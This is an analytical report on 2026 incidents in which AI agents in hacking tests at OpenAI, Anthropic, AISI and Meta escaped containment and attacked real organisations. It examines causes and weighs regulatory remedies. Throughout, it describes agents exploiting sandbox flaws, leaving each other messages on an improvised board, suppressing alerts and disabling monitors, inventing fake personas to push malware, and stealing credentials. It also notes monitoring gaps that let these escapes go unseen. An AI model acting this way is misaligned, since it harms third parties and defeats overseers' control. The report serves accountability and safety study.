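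The 6 per cent probability of inability is too low if the two signs are connected. An unable developer would seldom build a monitor from scratch in two weeks, but it might well do so by copying its peer's. If the peer's design raises an unable developer's chance of a quick repair from 10 to 50 per cent, the probabilities become 25 per cent for inability, 45 for unwillingness and 30 for organisational failure. The investigator should therefore be far less confident, even though the observed events are the same.

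Counting repeated reports as independent evidence causes the same error. Suppose a newspaper now reports that a manager refused to pay for the monitor, and that such a story is three times as likely to appear if the developer was unwilling as under either other cause. The probability of unwillingness rises from 45 to 71 per cent. If three newspapers print the story and the investigator counts each one separately, it rises to 96 per cent. But if all three got the story from the same former employee, the probability should stay at 71 per cent. In the OpenAI case, the company's technical report and the independent one both depend heavily on OpenAI's data, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between either report and Hugging Face's records would be.

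The conclusion also depends on the starting probabilities. An investigator who began with 80 per cent for inability and 10 per cent for each of the other two explanations would still put inability at 57 per cent after the quick repair and the connected peer sign. When two reasonable starting points lead to opposite conclusions, the investigator needs better evidence before accusing anyone.

A developer can also produce a favourable sign on purpose. Suppose that inability and unwillingness are the only possible explanations and equally likely at first, and that 80 per cent of unable developers would invite an outside evaluator after an incident but only 20 per cent of unwilling ones would. An invitation then raises the probability of inability from 50 to 80 per cent. Once unwilling developers learn that invitations win trust, perhaps 70 per cent of them will issue one, and an invitation then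 raises the probability only to 53 per cent. Volkswagen is an extreme case. Its cars with cheating software passed the laboratory test just as clean cars would, so regulators could not use a pass to tell them apart.

Evidence is hardest for a developer to stage when the developer created it before expecting an investigation and someone else now holds it. For example, an investigator could ask a testing partner for its emails about the network, or a cloud provider for bills that show when the monitors were running.

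## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, question by question

Most of what the public knows about the attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter account on 26 August 2026. OpenAI wrote both knowing how the events had ended and while several states were asking questions. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's package server, then broke into Hugging Face using exposed login details and flaws in its software.

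The dates below come from the technical report by OpenAI.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm. Staff trace it to the hacking test ExploitGym, and those on call advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After the package server fails, responders find that an intruder has administrator control of it |
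| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents collect Hugging Face login details and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raises another alarm, and staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
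| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents reached an outside website at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, so the rebuilt server contained them for about a day at most after the tests resumed. At Hugging Face, they went from running code on one server to having administrative control over several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Staff who reviewed the records once a day could have missed that whole expansion.

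OpenAI's investigators later found that agents had written their first file on the server in April and left their first message there on 12 May. These earlier events count as warnings only if somebody saw them at the time.

### What OpenAI and California say caused the attack

In its technical report, OpenAI calls the agents' behaviour an outlier, the product of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were impossible, the agents kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. In the shorter account, OpenAI also admits that it had not extended its strongest safeguards to all internal tests and had responded poorly to early warnings.

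The two documents differ by one word on those warnings. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says "should have". By writing "should", OpenAI concedes that it ought to have acted sooner, not only that it was able to. The difference may be unintentional, but the second version is probably more useful to California's lawyers.

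The combination of factors was also less surprising than OpenAI suggests. The attack was led by a research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI's models had never solved some of the ExploitGym tasks, and one of its teams had seen the message board in May. Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew, or could have looked up, each part of the explanation before the attack, but it seems that nobody had put the parts together.

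The California Attorney General makes a harsher case, alleging in the complaint filed on 16 November that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state blames the company's culture of growth and also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

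Attorney General Rob Bonta has been blunter outside court. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product". *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that he wrote in his newsletter that the company "disregarded red flags".

The complaint is worded more carefully on this point. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. A company that ignores a sign it understands is unwilling to act, while one that misses a sign may have an organisational failure or may have been unable to recognise it. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", meaning that it believes them but does not know them at first hand. This is understandable, since the state complains that OpenAI has given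 it few internal records.

The suit claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and that its testing is a public nuisance, which Xinhua explains as interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. In its announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

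California courts generally don't require proof of intent under the Unfair Competition Law, so the state could win on that claim without showing whether OpenAI was unwilling to contain its agents or merely badly organised. An investigator shouldn't treat a judgment against the company as a finding about the cause.

OpenAI's public response to the suit complains that California has singled the company out, and otherwise mostly describes what the company has done since July. Boone reports that these steps include a new framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. The response doesn't address the state's main allegations, which concern what OpenAI knew and did before the attack.

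A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had already sued OpenAI in September. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

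The nonprofit relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This would prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. The company could probably still dispute that it acted "knowingly", a word the nonprofit quotes from the computer crime law. That dispute would depend on who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

### How did OpenAI learn of the attack?

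In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That sentence directly follows a description of the break-in at Hugging Face, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI detected the break-in itself. But according to California, OpenAI claims it became aware of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack, days later.

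The technical report supports part of each version. OpenAI's own tool did raise the alarm on 19 July, but over strange activity on OpenAI's systems, which nothing yet connected to Hugging Face. By then OpenAI knew from Hugging Face's disclosure that someone had attacked Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had left behind, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those logins, and that the name of OpenAI's package server had turned up in its own investigation.

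So OpenAI discovered that its agents were misbehaving on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face was the one that discovered the attack on its own systems. KQED reports that Hugging Face also shut down the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI's sentence of 21 July is too strong if it refers to the whole attack. California's version leaves out the alarm of 19 July.

The messages the two companies exchanged on 17 July could settle what is still unclear. If Hugging Face mentioned OpenAI's server that day, OpenAI was told where to look two days before its own alarm. If they discussed only customer data, OpenAI's account is more plausible. Hugging Face should have copies of the messages, so an investigator wouldn't have to rely on OpenAI for them.

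The answer affects the diagnosis less than the argument over it might suggest. California can say without contradiction that OpenAI knew its tests lacked safeguards but did not know its agents had escaped. Knowledge of the missing safeguards is relevant to whether OpenAI chose to take a risk, while knowledge of the escape shows how well it was monitoring its agents.

### Was there a clear duty?

Ambiguity in the standards explains little about the escape. OpenAI can argue that it kept its written promise to use sandboxes, and California's AI law probably didn't require it to report a hack that injured nobody. But the company hasn't suggested that it thought its agents were allowed to enter another firm's computers, and it writes that the incident "should never have occurred".

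OpenAI's rules may have been unclear about what staff had to do when an agent misbehaved. The company says it is now writing clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. If the rules in June didn't cover these points, the staff who let the ExploitGym run continue may not have disobeyed any instruction. That would excuse the staff more than OpenAI, which wrote the rules and knew better than anyone how capable its agents were becoming. Vague rules are better evidence of organisational failure than of inability.

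OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and the version in force in June would help decide the point. It would also be a good test of California's allegation that the company broke its own policies. If the plan required staff to stop any run whose agents got round a network restriction, the allegation is strong. If it covered only conventional security incidents, the state would have to identify another policy that OpenAI broke.

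### Could OpenAI have prevented the attack?

The unknown flaws are OpenAI's best evidence of inability. They were in another company's software, and OpenAI says it had "tested and validated" the sandbox. On 6 July, after the repairs to the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the server failed, which gave anyone who saw them some reason to think the repairs had worked. The agents then got out through a different flaw.

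The same flaws can also suggest unwillingness. Before July, many research runs shared one login to the package server, and agents used that login as a starting point for taking over the server. OpenAI withdrew the shared login from new runs within about a day of discovering the takeover, so separating the runs earlier can't have been very hard.

A record of how OpenAI tested the sandbox would show how strong the evidence behind "tested and validated" is. The date of the tests matters because a sandbox that held against last year's models may not hold against this year's. The scope matters too, because a sandbox could pass a test for direct internet connections while the package server remained a way out. If the testers had used a model as capable as the one that escaped, and had also examined the package server, OpenAI's claim of inability would be much stronger.

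The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse on technical grounds. OpenAI's replay suggests that its current monitors would have raised an alarm in time, and it was already running monitors on other work. Boone notes that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This makes it less certain that a monitor would have prevented the attack, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had none on these tests.

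### Who at OpenAI knew?

It may be that nobody was equipped to interpret the late-May sighting. Agents were not known for leaving each other notes, so a team that found one might have thought it was just a curiosity. OpenAI writes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A note between agents might have seemed like a matter for alignment researchers, while a network breach is usually one for security engineers, so each group could have assumed that the other was responsible for the sighting.

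But the team also saw agents reach the internet without permission, and recognising that as a breach of the rules takes no special expertise. If the team reported it and nobody responded, or if it had nowhere to report it, the failure was organisational. If a manager understood the report and let the runs continue, that was a choice. OpenAI has not said which team it was or whom it told. The team's messages from that week, and any replies, would show which of these happened.

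According to the technical report, the research agents that rebuilt the message board on 8 July had trained while the original board and the forbidden internet access were available. OpenAI thinks this training reinforced the habit of using improvised channels and probably made the package server a more obvious place for a message board. By leaving the problem in place after May, the company lost about six weeks and may also have trained its agents to do the same thing again.

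On 26 May, agents in another research run used exposed Hugging Face credentials to create a repository on the company's platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. It is still relevant to California's allegation that OpenAI overlooked signs that its agents were misusing other companies' resources. If staff saw the activity in May, it strongly supports the allegation. If investigators reconstructed it only after the attack, it shows poor monitoring but not that anyone disregarded a warning. The date of the first internal message about it would show which of these happened.

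Agents scanning OpenAI's research network set off the alarm on 27 June. An engineer on call could honestly have thought that agents in a hacking test were carrying out the test as intended. But the agents were supposed to attack assigned targets, which did not include OpenAI's network. The substitution test, with engineers from other companies as the peers, would help decide between these readings.

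OpenAI's description of this alarm is puzzling. According to the technical report, responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and a route into the network. Yet the report also says that when responders dealt with the takeover of the server on 5 and 6 July, the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

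The on-call staff may have understood the message board in June without their leaders ever hearing about it, though that would be surprising, since both groups worked on incident response. Or OpenAI may have described the June alarm using knowledge it gained later, in which case perhaps nobody in incident response recognised the message board until after the attack. The original record of the 27 June alarm, with the times of any later edits, should show which explanation is right. It should also show who received the advice not to stop the run. If one of the leaders did, OpenAI would need to correct its account of what the leaders knew.

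The restart on 7 July is the decision that matters most. As part of the repairs, the responders revoked the agents' logins and restricted what agents could ask the server to do, which suggests that they suspected agents of at least part of the damage. They may also have thought they had fixed the problem. If so, the restart was an honest mistake about whether the repairs had worked, made by people who didn't know that agents were cooperating.

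On the less favourable reading, someone allowed the hacking tests to resume two days after discovering that an intruder had taken over the server, with no monitor on the tests and no full explanation of what had happened. If a manager knew all this and went ahead, they accepted the risk on OpenAI's behalf. But perhaps nobody actually decided to resume the tests. OpenAI now plans to specify who can approve a restart, so in July the tests may have come back on when the server did.

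The most valuable undisclosed document in the case is therefore any record of the approval to restart. It would show who approved the restart, if anyone did, and might list what that person had read. If no record exists and other restarts at OpenAI also went unrecorded, that would be fairly good evidence of organisational failure. If OpenAI normally kept records of approvals and only this one is missing, an investigator should find out why.

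### Did OpenAI save money or time?

OpenAI has more or less admitted that looser controls on hacking tests let research go faster. In its July statement, it wrote that it was introducing stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". This supports California's view that safety and speed were in competition at the company. It doesn't show that anyone compared them before the attack, because a company may not learn how much a precaution slows it down until it takes that precaution.

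California's growth theory has particular trouble explaining the restart. Neither model in the attack needed an ExploitGym score before launch, since OpenAI never meant to release one model and was already selling the other. OpenAI may have had other reasons to hurry, such as wanting the results for its next models or an internal deadline for its researchers. The test schedule, and any plan for using the scores, would show whether waiting a week or two would have delayed anything.

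The gap in monitoring gives the state a better but incomplete argument. The message board first appeared during training, and OpenAI has not said whether those training runs had monitors. If they did, and the monitors raised alarms, then OpenAI already had the precaution in place and failed to act on the results. If they didn't, the next question is how OpenAI decided which runs to monitor.

A list of monitored runs from the spring, with reasons for leaving others out, would be much better evidence than a general description of the company's culture. California also points out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it hard for the company to claim that it never considered the danger, but they don't show how it chose which runs to monitor.

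### The likeliest diagnosis

On the public evidence, organisational failure is the most likely main cause. It explains why the late-May sighting led to no known action, why the alarm in June didn't stop the run, and why leaders dealt with the July takeover without knowing about the message board. Inability partly explains why isolation failed, but it explains much less of what happened after 5 July, when the company had new evidence that its repairs might not be enough and could have left the tests off.

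Unwillingness remains possible, and the best places to look for it are the restart and the decision about which runs to monitor. Each could have been an honest mistake or a calculated risk. California's claim that OpenAI acted knowingly is plausible if it means the company knew its hacking tests had fewer safeguards than its products, since OpenAI says so itself. No public document so far supports the stronger claim that managers understood the agents were escaping and let them continue.

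This diagnosis deserves some suspicion because it relies heavily on OpenAI's account. Unknown flaws and a warning that went astray are less embarrassing for a company than a manager who chose speed. OpenAI was also slow to give details. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for "radical transparency" and the details of the hack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The technical report provided many of those details, but it deals mainly with what the agents did. OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how its staff respond to such incidents. That review, with its interview notes, would be more useful for finding the cause than another account of the hack.

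The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, supervised the investigation. The papers it received before July would show whether the warnings about the forbidden internet access reached it or stopped at a lower level. If they reached it, the company's most senior safety body had a chance to act.

These records should still exist. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that on 4 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. The wording is broad, but OpenAI could argue that it doesn't cover the use of Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, which the company regards as unconnected to the intrusion. It would be sensible for an investigator to ask explicitly for records of that use.

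The diagnosis would change to unwillingness if a manager had read the records of 27 June and 5 July and approved the 7 July restart to keep to a schedule. That diagnosis would apply even if nobody knew about the flaws the agents used the next day. If the person who approved the restart had seen only a note that the server was working again, organisational failure would remain the better explanation.

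## The Anthropic incidents and what comparison between organisations shows

In four sets of hacking tests between January and July 2026, Anthropic's agents could reach the internet without breaking through anything because somebody had left a connection open. Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, had built all the tests.

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and halted all its hacking tests the same day. It found three intrusions by 24 July, told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published an account on 30 July. This response was quick, but the oldest intrusion, which this search missed, dated from January, so evidence of an open connection had been in the company's records for about six months.

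### What the agents did

The instructions in all four cases told the model that it had no internet access. None of them listed the systems it was allowed to attack.

In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its target and could not abandon the task. It found an outside organisation's machine, read a password in a file there and took administrator control. It then collected more login details and read one person's personal information.

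Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise in four runs. Across those runs, it took login details and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account.

An internal research model lost its target when the test automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 possible targets, broke into one company's systems and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

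Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. It needed an email address to register, so it looked for a phone number and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, then found a free email service that PyPI accepted. Anthropic believes the 15 systems that installed the package all belonged to security firms that scan new packages for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's live database.

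Outsiders could check part of this. *The recent Anthropic security incident* (Hakan, 2026) uses public logs to show that the package appeared on 18 July and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes, whereas Anthropic had said it was available for about an hour. The logs also show 19 downloads that day by the standard installation tool, which is compatible with 15 systems because one system can download a package more than once. The differences are small, but the logs are useful because Anthropic does not control them.

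Anthropic's second search covered 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic reports that the search found the same four incidents and no others that were as severe. The search found the Mythos 5 case, which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct.

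### The same four questions

Anthropic clearly meant the tests to be sealed, since it told its models that they were, but it is less clear who was responsible for making sure of this. In July the company blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which would suggest that the standard was ambiguous, but it has since described the problem as a misconfiguration, which could be a simple mistake. The contract and the emails about the network would show which it was, but neither company has published them.

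Anthropic could have prevented the intrusions. During its security drive that spring, it had already begun blocking outgoing traffic by default on its own computing clusters. Anthropic admits that "what this work missed was evaluations", especially those run by third parties. It can more plausibly claim inability when it comes to the models' behaviour, because nobody knows how to train a model that reliably behaves well. But the company had never tested how its models would act in a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated signs and had no permitted solution.

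The hardest question to answer from public evidence is who knew about the connection. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew of the mistake until July, whereas OpenAI has admitted that its staff saw warnings in May and June. This difference favours Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published a comparable timeline of what its staff saw.

Anthropic reviewed only a sample of transcripts, so it was likely to miss the four incidents, which involved just seven runs. If it had sampled 1 per cent of runs at random, it would have had about a 7 per cent chance of including any of the seven. Even a 10 per cent sample would have missed all of them almost half the time. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were. A simple alarm for failed attempts to abandon a task might have worked better than sampling in January, when the model tried to give up eight times.

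Anthropic admits that it produced training environments faster than it could vet them, and that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The intrusions happened in tests, not in these training environments. Anthropic suspected in August that flawed training had contributed to the models' behaviour, but its later analysis found no single root cause. The admissions are better evidence of how Anthropic handled warnings in general than of what caused the intrusions. Its handling of warnings resembles that of OpenAI, whose on-call staff advised in June that a run did not need to be stopped.

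Saving money is a poor explanation for the open connection, because checking the connection would have cost almost nothing. Saving money could explain why Anthropic had no live monitoring and relied on samples, but the company has not said why it made those choices.

A decision about Mythos 5 deserves more suspicion. Anthropic trained two versions of the model, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it cannot complete a task and one without them. The company had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and little evidence that they helped. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it, expecting customers to prefer it too. The company now calls the omission a mistake and writes that it "won't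 accept this sort of compromise" with more powerful models.

California's lawyers would rely heavily on such an admission from OpenAI. Anthropic's admission shows that usability influenced a decision about safety training, but the small difference in test scores gave Anthropic little warning of what the model would do. In a later experiment, a version trained on more of these exercises scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This gap probably overstates what Anthropic gave up, because it had only a few early exercises when it made the choice. The decision cannot explain the other three incidents, which involved different models.

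None of the four causes fits the open connection perfectly. Organisational failure comes closest, because Anthropic's staff knew that the tests had to be sealed and whoever set up the network could have found out that they were not, but nobody checked the network against that requirement. If nobody at either company knew that the connection was open, carelessness describes the fault better. An email from before July that mentioned the connection would change the diagnosis, and if a manager had read it and let the tests continue, the failure would be unwillingness.

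### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model in a test. It said its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three models it had identified by then, had stopped on its own.

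By 31 August the company was describing the incidents as a failure of both security and alignment. On 9 September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

Experiments had given Anthropic reason to change its mind. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident separately, they judged 79 per cent of the results to have come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1 per cent of its actions. The research model had originally decided to stop, but when Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of reruns. It might have stopped later in the others, but Anthropic could no longer treat the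 original decision as typical.

Anthropic's first account was therefore much more accurate about what had happened than about why. It correctly described the route to the internet and three intrusions, but missed a fourth. Its explanation relied on the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims on that basis. An investigator who has not seen a company's messages would make much the same mistake by accepting its statement that it did not know about an open connection.

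Some of the unreliability came from Anthropic's wish to disclose the incidents quickly, and a regulator that demands a report within days should expect its explanation to be provisional. Not every revision made the company look worse. In July it wrote only that 15 real systems had run the package. It later came to believe that all of them were security scanners, which makes the harm seem smaller.

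The newer explanation, which stresses misalignment, could even help Anthropic by making the failure look more like inability. Misalignment is an unsolved research problem, whereas leaving a connection unchecked is an avoidable mistake. Anthropic has not used this explanation as an excuse, and still says that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can test its interpretation.

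METR is better placed to do so. Its agreement with Anthropic covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, with an option to extend. By early December, METR had published no findings on the four incidents. Neither the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues nor METR's November assessment identifies who knew about the open connection.

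### The UK institute and Meta

AISI opened its connection on purpose, partly so that agents could download tools. It ran seven models on its exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, although they had similar numbers of runs (43 and 35). Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, so they are weak evidence of how often either model would misbehave.

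That agent proposed malicious code to a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent's reply to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no real-world harm from the attempt.

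AISI could have restricted the connection, since it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. Its staff also knew the connection was open, whereas nobody has shown that Anthropic's staff knew theirs was. AISI's staff failed to anticipate that agents would use the connection against real people. The agents began doing so on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's agents had needed unknown flaws to get out, whereas AISI's test gave agents internet access from the start, so anyone at AISI who read the disclosure had good reason to reconsider the test.

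The most likely diagnosis is again organisational failure. AISI exists to measure how capable models are becoming, and it had the controls to limit them, but it did not use what it had learned about their capabilities to revise its decisions about controls. In some runs, badly written instructions also led the agent to think that no permitted solution existed. The instructions are only part of the explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

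Meta has disclosed much less. On 5 August it said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access during a test, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta promised a report when it finished its investigation, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

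In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) raised the right subjects, including sandboxing, real-time detection and how Meta authorises tests with reduced safeguards. Without answers on these, an investigator can say how Meta's model got out but not why Meta failed to prevent it.

### Does a shared failure excuse anyone?

Several of that summer's containment failures had the same source, tests by Irregular, so the number of organisations affected does not show that containment was beyond all of them. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's. OpenAI disclosed that its models, too, had reached the internet through a misconfigured Irregular test, separately from the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted in Willison (2026), the models exploited a real website whose name matched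 that of the fictional target. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) notes how closely this resembles Anthropic's case. Google's three intrusions also began in a test by Irregular.

An investigator should therefore not count these as four independent failures of isolation. The missing check does count separately for each company, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each let Irregular test a model, and apparently none of them made sure the environment was sealed. The check is easy and cheap, so neither inability nor a wish to save money explains the omission well. Each company may have assumed that Irregular, as a specialist firm, had sealed the environment.

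The table compares the organisations by how their agents got out and by what they were already doing elsewhere.

| Organisation | How agents reached outside systems | Relevant precaution already in use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face attack) | They exploited unknown flaws in a package server | Live monitoring of most internal coding work |
| Anthropic | Somebody left a connection open by mistake | Blocking of outgoing traffic on its own clusters |
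| AISI | Staff opened the connection on purpose | Fine-grained network controls in its other tests |
| Meta | Somebody left a connection open by mistake | Not public |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each had a precaution that could have prevented or limited the harm, but did not apply it to the tests that went wrong. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could have contained the agents. The Hugging Face attack is the only case in which agents defeated a barrier meant to contain them, and even there the lack of monitoring was avoidable.

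Organisations that avoided an incident would be even better evidence, but it is hard to be sure any did. METR (2026) reported in August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because Anthropic's first scan missed an intrusion.

A shared pressure to save money would explain at most some of these omissions. It could explain why OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all lacked live monitoring on the tests that failed, since monitoring uses a lot of computing power. But Anthropic and AISI also left out instructions about which systems or methods were off limits, and these would have cost nothing. The explanation is especially weak for AISI, which has no product to sell.

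A shared assumption that these tests were safe explains more of the pattern. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk" because nothing inside it is real. AISI's appeal to common practice suggests that others in the field thought similarly. People who held this assumption would leave out easy precautions as well as difficult ones, whether they worked for a company or a government.

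That does not rule out commercial pressure altogether. People can easily keep an assumption that saves them all time and computing power, and a public tester may copy the habits of the companies whose models it tests. Irregular's correspondence with its clients before July would help an investigator judge how good an excuse the habit is. If even one client asked for proof that the environment was sealed, the others could hardly say that no competent developer would have thought to.

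## Which regulatory tools suit which cause

Fining AISI would move public money between government accounts and do little to correct the belief that a hacking test is safe because everything inside it is fictional. A fine might work well on a company that had left out monitors to save computing power. Regulators should match the tool to the cause and, while the cause is uncertain, prefer tools that do little harm if the guess is wrong.

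### When the developer could not contain its agents

If a developer lacked the knowledge to contain its agent, a shared technical standard can supply that knowledge by turning what another developer learned from an accident into a design that others can copy. For hacking tests, a standard might require two independent barriers between the agent and the internet. It might also require someone who didn't build the network to check it on the day of the test.

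Such a standard could be out of date within months. It could also preserve a mistake, because AISI was following common practice when it left its connection open. Requiring a result as well as a design would be safer. For example, before other agents use a sandbox, a developer might have to put it inside a second sandbox and let its most capable model try to escape from the first, then repeat the test for each stronger model.

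Help from a public testing body is most useful to small firms. A government institute with early access to advanced models could use them to search a small firm's software for flaws. The firm should remain responsible for the result, so that it can't blame an escape on the officials who approved its sandbox.

A developer that knows what to build still needs time to build it. A regulator can set a deadline, as Congress did for car exhaust, and attach conditions to any extension. An AI developer might get 90 days to strengthen its agents' isolation, provided that it monitors every test live until then.

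If no available precaution can contain the agent, the regulator's remaining tool is to bar the developer from running it. British safety inspectors have had a similar power since 1974. If they believe an activity risks serious personal injury, they can issue a prohibition notice, which can stop the activity at once, without having to show that anyone has broken the law. A bar on AI tests could cover only one model in one kind of test if the danger is limited to that, so the developer could keep using the model elsewhere.

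*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a broader proposal from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each limit. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when nobody yet knows how to contain the next model. But a limit on intelligence would do little about an open connection, because even a fairly weak model can use one.

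### When it was saving money

If a developer left out a precaution to save money, giving it more time only prolongs the saving. The regulator has to make taking the precaution cheaper than leaving it out. State penalties of a few million dollars are too small to do that for a large company, but a penalty tied to revenue can be large enough. The EU's AI Act allows fines on makers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. Even a one-in-twenty chance of paying that much is an expected loss of $30 million, six times the $5 million cost of the delay in the earlier example.

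Few firms pay the maximum, though, and revenue is a poor measure of a research company that has raised billions from investors and sold little. Higher fines may also achieve less than they seem to. *Building Better Compliance* discusses work by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, who found that American agencies had pursued fewer cases against companies since the early 2000s but obtained larger fines. Their data, which included consumer complaints and whistleblower reports, suggested that companies were still not deterred enough.

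Personal liability targets the manager who made the decision. In *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance*, Sooy (2016) had 480 participants play managers. They could follow a costly rule about pollution or what to tell investors, or break it for higher profits and pay. Sooy varied the size of the fine, whether it fell on the manager or the firm, and whether the manager had to admit fault.

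In one study, when the penalty fell on the manager, the prospect of admitting fault made participants comply more often, do more than the minimum, and be more likely to see the choice as an ethical one. It had no added effect when the penalty fell on the firm. The effect on real executives could be smaller because the violations were hypothetical. Still, the result suggests that a settlement with a developer should state which manager approved the test, since a payment without any admission may look like another business expense.

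Personal liability gives managers a reason to avoid hearing bad news, which would make organisational failure more likely. It would be better to limit liability to people who understood a danger and went ahead, or who suppressed a warning.

Audits raise the chance that a firm gets caught. In Becker's formula, doubling that chance has the same effect as doubling the penalty. An auditor who reads the monitoring logs may also find an unmonitored test before any agent escapes from it, so the regulator can act on the omission without waiting for someone to be harmed.

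A firm that rejects a rule on principle needs a formal way to argue for an alternative. US workplace safety law lets an employer apply for a variance, which is permission to use another method if it protects workers equally well. Under a similar process, a developer that thinks sealed tests are worthless could offer to leave the connection to outside systems open and have someone watch it constantly. A developer that never applied would find it harder to claim afterwards that it had acted on principle.

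### When the rule was unclear

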